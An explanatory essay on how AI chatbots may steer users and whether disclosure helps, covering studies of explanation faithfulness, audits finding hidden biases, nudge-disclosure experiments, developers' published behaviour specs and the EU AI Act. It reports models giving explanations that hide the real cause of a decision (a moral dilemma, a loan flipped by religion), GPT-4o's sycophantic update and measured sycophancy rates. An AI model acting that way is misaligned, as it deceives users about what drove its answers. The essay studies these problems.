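A model's explanation of its answer can help predict how it will answer similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other AI models then predicted what the first model would answer about a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of their mistakes, but about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all the predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

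Users cannot tell just from reading a model's explanation of its answer whether that explanation is misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next.

How the user phrases the question may matter. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adapted the donation bet and found that models were less likely to acknowledge bias in an answer they had already given than to predict it in a future one. So the patient may learn more from "Would you answer differently if I were leaning toward physiotherapy?" than from "Did my preference affect your answer?" But he could just as quickly state that preference in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes, which doesn't depend on how well the model can describe itself.

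Training can improve these reports. The same researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate role. In tests of whether a reply involved flattery, lying, cheating or similar behavior, this role scored an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.776 for an ordinary follow-up question. Two larger models trained on the same material scored below 0.7, which suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in two smaller models, so the question is open. Users can't add this training to a commercial chatbot.

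### Reading the displayed reasoning

Many chatbots display their reasoning or a summary of it. When the reasoning mentions an influence, as Qwen3.6's often did in the donation task, anyone who reads it can detect the influence. When it doesn't, readers are poor at working out what mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Mosh Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning that two models had produced for simple math problems. For each marked sentence, participants had to say which of four earlier sentences the model would have needed to write it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a stricter test than noticing that an answer favors surgery, but it shows that reasoning which reads like a train of thought can mislead people about which steps led to which.

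Visible reasoning can also make an answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge answers to science and math problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. These acceptance rates follow from the accuracy figures in the study:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
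|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for full reasoning, which mostly raised acceptance of right answers. Summaries of the reasoning, which the big commercial chatbots usually show, made little difference. Only arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Each group had 25 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but asking a chatbot for the case against its own answer is easy.

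Displayed reasoning can itself influence users, much as tone does. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that showed a short "thinking" message before giving advice on personal problems. Messages about emotional support made the chatbot seem warmer and more caring, while messages about expertise made it seem more competent and trustworthy. The researchers controlled what the messages said, so the results are evidence about designed displays, not about reasoning that a model learned to produce in training. A patient who opens the reasoning to check for influence may end up trusting the chatbot more for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

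### What outside auditors can do

Auditors can search for influences that nobody suspected, and collect enough replies to detect small ones. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this search for seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. An AI model reads a few applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. The system then writes matched versions of each application, with and without the detail, and counts how often the decision changes. It keeps only details that the tested model seldom cites as a justification in its reasoning. Besides race and gender, the searches found that Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing influenced decisions.

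In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Religion appeared in the reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. An applicant would see only one decision and a sensible reason for it, so they could not detect the pattern however carefully they read.

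Testing many details increases the risk of false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of details they test. This moderately increases the number of replies needed. To detect a 70% skew, an auditor checking the back-pain chatbot for 100 habits would need about 113 replies, compared with 47 for a single habit, and could use the same replies to test all 100.

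Large effects are cheap to investigate. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost at $1 to $2 per behavior for an AI agent that edits a prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 replies to each version. In their tests, three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI model predict which edits would change the behavior. Outsiders may therefore lose little by not seeing inside the model when a change of wording can expose the influence. Thirty replies are far too few to detect small effects, though. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 55% would take about 1,565 replies to each version.

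Failing to find a skew does not show that a model is fair. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* counted a detail as harmless only if about 100 replies showed that the model's rate was between 35% and 65%. A chatbot that listed surgery first 60% of the time could pass that test.

Auditors also see only the chatbot they test, normally without a particular user's saved memories or the instructions a business has added. If a private clinic used a system prompt to tell the model to favor surgery, auditors who tested only the underlying model would miss it. Someone would have to test the clinic's own chatbot.

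## Does telling people about a nudge make it transparent?

Telling people about a nudge makes it transparent only if they understand the message and can connect it to the choice they are making. In experiments outside AI, telling people about a nudge rarely changed what they chose, but in several of the studies that checked whether participants understood the message, half or fewer did. AI developers publish long documents about how they want their chatbots to behave, but users would have to work out for themselves how these apply to a particular reply.

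### Do nudges work best in the dark?

Bovens wrote in 2008 that nudges "work best in the dark". He imagined a billboard beside a canteen's food line explaining that people tend to take what they see first, that many customers are trying to lose weight, and that the staff have put the healthier snacks first to help them. He expected the billboard to weaken the nudge.

He reasoned that people correct themselves once they see what has been driving their choice. Car buyers, for example, readily add an expensive radio to a new car but wouldn't spend that much on the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they usually try to be consistent, either by skipping the radio or by deciding that it must be worth buying the next day too. Awareness can therefore push people in either direction, and experiments are needed to measure its average effect.

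### What happened when researchers told people

Most of the experiments in Michaelsen's 2024 review concern defaults, options that the designer selects in advance. In the largest group of experiments, participants made choices with real consequences, such as giving part of a payment to charity, doing extra work for the researchers or choosing food. The researchers showed only some participants a message about the default.

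In this group, only Gråd and colleagues (2021) found that the message weakened the default. The share of people who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. Most of the other studies found no significant difference, and in a few, at least one version of the message made people follow the default more often.

Michaelsen also reports two exceptions elsewhere. In a hypothetical apartment purchase, disclosing the default reduced choices of luxury features but not of environmentally friendly ones. In a lottery experiment, disclosing a nudge toward a high-risk, high-payoff gamble reduced its effect. Both nudges encouraged people to spend or risk more, whereas many of the others promoted charity, health or the environment. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the nudge suits people's values and interests. If so, the reassuring results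 may not apply to a chatbot that promotes its owner's products.

Zhuo and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment most similar to a chatbot listing products. They displayed products in order of carbon footprint to encourage green shopping, and telling shoppers about the order did not change what they chose. The shoppers may have been happy to see the greenest products first, and might have reacted differently if told that the shop had put its most profitable products first.

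An unchanged average can also hide opposite reactions. In *When Nudges Speak Up*, Lau describes a 2025 experiment in which Tobias Schütze and colleagues asked 623 people how much of €10 they would give to charity. Some saw €10 already filled in, and some of these also saw a message saying that the researchers had preselected the amount to maximize donations. On average, the message had no effect. But among people who took longer to decide, those who saw it gave €5.73, while those who didn't gave €4.20. Slow deciders prone to reactance, a tendency to push back against perceived pressure, were more likely to reject the default and give nothing, especially when the message was in bold.

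These results are weaker evidence against Bovens than they look. Average donations were between €4 and €5 in every group, including one where the default donation was €0, so the default had little effect that disclosure could have weakened. Reading the message may also have slowed some people down, so the slow deciders who saw it may have been different kinds of people from the slow deciders who didn't.

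### Did participants understand the messages?

Michaelsen mainly doubts that the messages left people much better informed. When several research teams, including Zhuo and colleagues, checked participants' understanding with simple multiple-choice questions, only about half or fewer answered correctly. Many people also notice a supposedly hidden default without help. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants did so, and a message pointing out the preselected option raised the share only to almost 60%. Experiments like these compare two partly informed groups, so they can miss a real effect of awareness.

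Suppose a default raises donations by 20 percentage points among people who don't notice it and has no effect on people who do. If a third notice it unaided, the average effect is about 13 points. If 60% notice it after a message, the average effect is 8 points. The message reduces the average effect by only about 5 points, even though the default has no effect on anyone who notices it. An experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

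The message can also influence people by itself. Paunov and colleagues tested one without the default it described, and found that the message changed behavior somewhat more than the default did. Another message told participants that following the default would guarantee that the researchers could "accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work before they are paid. Unlike patients using a clinic's chatbot, these participants had a reason to do what the researchers seemed to want.

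Michaelsen proposes that a message meant to prevent manipulation should tell people at least that someone is trying to influence them, and in which direction. Many messages in the experiments left out at least one of these. The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment included both, and 60% of the customers who saw them still reported no bias.

The stakes in most of these studies were also low, since participants gave up only a little effort or money they had just received. And the researchers announced the nudges, which participants may have seen as honest. In some studies, people thought worse of the designers when they learned about a nudge only afterwards. A patient who learned from a newspaper that his chatbot favored surgery might well be angrier than one who had read a notice before asking.

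### Do people accept the nudge, or fail to resist it?

The finding that people follow a nudge they know about could mean that they are content with the choice it encourages. If so, disclosure respects them and has no downside for the designer. But the finding could also mean that they can't correct for the nudge's influence, in which case disclosure mainly protects the designer from criticism.

Michaelsen leans toward the first interpretation. Participants generally didn't judge a disclosed nudge or its designer harshly. In the few studies that checked awareness, people who knew about the nudge seemed to act much like those who didn't. With so many trials, strong disapproval would probably have shown up in some of them.

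Chatbot studies give more reason to worry about the second. In the fund experiment, investors who knew about the bank's bonus followed bad advice about as often as those who didn't, and it is hard to believe they were content to pay higher fees.

Researchers can't tell which interpretation is right from people's choices alone. They would also have to record people's preferences before the nudge. If someone says beforehand that she would rather keep her bonus, understands the message about the default and donates anyway, she has lost some control over her decision, unlike someone who wanted to donate all along.

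Defaults also suit disclosure unusually well, because anyone who understands the message can undo the nudge with a click. De Marco and Douglas distinguish seeing a nudge from being able to resist it, and the two are often separate in a chatbot's replies. A patient who learns that a reply uses one-sided framing can restate the figures the other way, but won't know how much to discount each claim after learning only that the chatbot tends to sound too confident.

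The most useful disclosure would describe the particular reply, for example, "I gave surgery's success rate and physiotherapy's failure rate." But a chatbot that could detect this framing could also remove it by giving both rates for both treatments. Disclosure is better suited to influences that no reply can avoid, such as the order in which it lists the treatments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

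Developers mostly disclose their aims. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It revised the spec on October 29, 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both companies train their models to follow these documents.

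OpenAI's earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, includes the aim of not steering users with an agenda. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in the October version, OpenAI wants the model to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

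OpenAI wants its models to influence people in some open ways. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it must leave the decision to the user.

The new Spec also has an example involving dessert, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation either to place the order without comment or to refuse flatly. In the approved reply, GPT asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. In Hansen and Jespersen's scheme, that question is a transparent type 2 nudge.

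Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This disclosure test resembles Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, and it too fails when nobody asks about the influence. It also fails when the influence comes from a habit the model hasn't detected.

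The constitution also prohibits Claude from deliberately creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasize and frame things compassionately, provided that it doesn't mislead, which Anthropic calls being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". However, a patient who reads a gentle account of surgery can't tell whether it is misleading.

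| Feature | OpenAI's published aim | Anthropic's published aim |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Approach questions objectively unless asked to take a side | No deliberately misleading framing, but compassionate emphasis is acceptable |
| Tone | Adapt style to the user, without telling people what they seem to want to hear | Be caring without flattery |
| Ordering | Covered only by the general aim of objectivity | Covered only by the general aim of balance |
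| Hedging | Be truthful about what the model is uncertain about | Be calibrated and open about confidence |

OpenAI now publishes less about tone than it used to. The August 2026 version of its guidance had a section on style, which included an instruction to be warm. 日本時事新聞 reports that the October version drops most such guidance and deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. This gives users more say, but anyone who wonders why a reply is so encouraging has less to look up. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted material, such as an instruction to love humanity, was about more than style.

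### What a published aim leaves out

A published aim provides type transparency at most. Bovens's billboard would name the technique, its direction and the reason for it right beside the food, whereas the Model Spec is a long document on another website. OpenAI relies mainly on the Spec to let people who use its own products find out the important rules behind a model's behavior. But if only half of participants understand a short message placed next to a choice, far fewer patients will find the relevant passage and apply it to a reply about back pain.

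The Spec also doesn't show a patient whether a private clinic has told its GPT-based chatbot to take a side, which OpenAI allows within limits. He may not know, either, when the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations has shaped a reply. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec requires GPT to work remembered information into its replies silently or naturally when possible. Suppose the patient mentioned months ago that he was afraid of operations. A reply that now dwells on physiotherapy may be considerate, but unless it mentions the earlier remark, he can't tell that another patient would have received a different reply. Many users would find constant reminders tiresome, so OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this rule, but users then have more trouble detecting what shaped a reply.

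Training can also fail to achieve a developer's published aim. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although its Spec prohibited this, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. A user who had trusted the Spec would have had less reason to suspect the flattery. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

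Developers could instead publish measurements of how their models behave. Anthropic has done this for sycophancy, which it found in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Someone who asks Claude about a quarrel with a partner can learn from this figure that the risk is substantial and higher than for most subjects. They still don't know whether their conversation is among the 25%, so they would have to test it by asking again from the partner's point of view.

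A measurement would help the patient more if it gave the direction of the influence. If he read "Our model tends to agree with you," he would know to discount its agreement, and if he read "Our model lists surgery first in 70% of replies," he would know to ignore the order. Both statements describe a type of influence, not a particular instance, but they make an instance easier to spot because he knows what to look for.

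### What EU law prohibits

Disclosure is voluntary in most of these cases, but the European Union bans some kinds of influence. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

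The ban is narrower than this phrase suggests, because it covers only techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves manipulative.

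In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission applies the article to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because people rate those techniques highly, even if nobody intended this. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude habits that a model picked up in training, but a technique can qualify by its effect as well as its aim. The guidelines are not binding, and courts may read the article more narrowly.

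Framing and hedging are the most likely of the four features to fall under the ban, at least when a business uses them deliberately. Suppose a clinic instructs its chatbot to describe surgery by its success rate and to hedge only about physiotherapy, and a patient has an operation he would otherwise have refused and suffers a serious complication. The harm is clearly significant. The clinic could reply that every figure was correct and that the patient could have worked out the failure rate himself, so the case would depend on whether the wording appreciably impaired his decision.

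Tone could qualify through the stance a chatbot takes, for example if its constant agreement encouraged someone to stop taking essential medicine, but a warm style alone almost certainly would not. Order is the least likely to qualify, because its measured effects on people are small. Much commercial steering would also cause too little harm to qualify. A reader who buys a sponsored novel loses a few dollars, and in the two examples from the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost about 2% to 5% of the final value.

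The Act's introductory text covers techniques that people know about but still can't control or resist, as in the second interpretation of the disclosure experiments. A clinic therefore could not rely on a notice saying "this assistant may promote our services" if patients who read it still couldn't correct for the slant.

An injured patient would have trouble proving any of this from his own conversation. He would need to show that he would have decided differently without the slant, but he has only one reply to go on. A regulator could compare many replies from the clinic's chatbot with replies from the same model without the clinic's instructions, and test both versions on people to see how much their choices differ.
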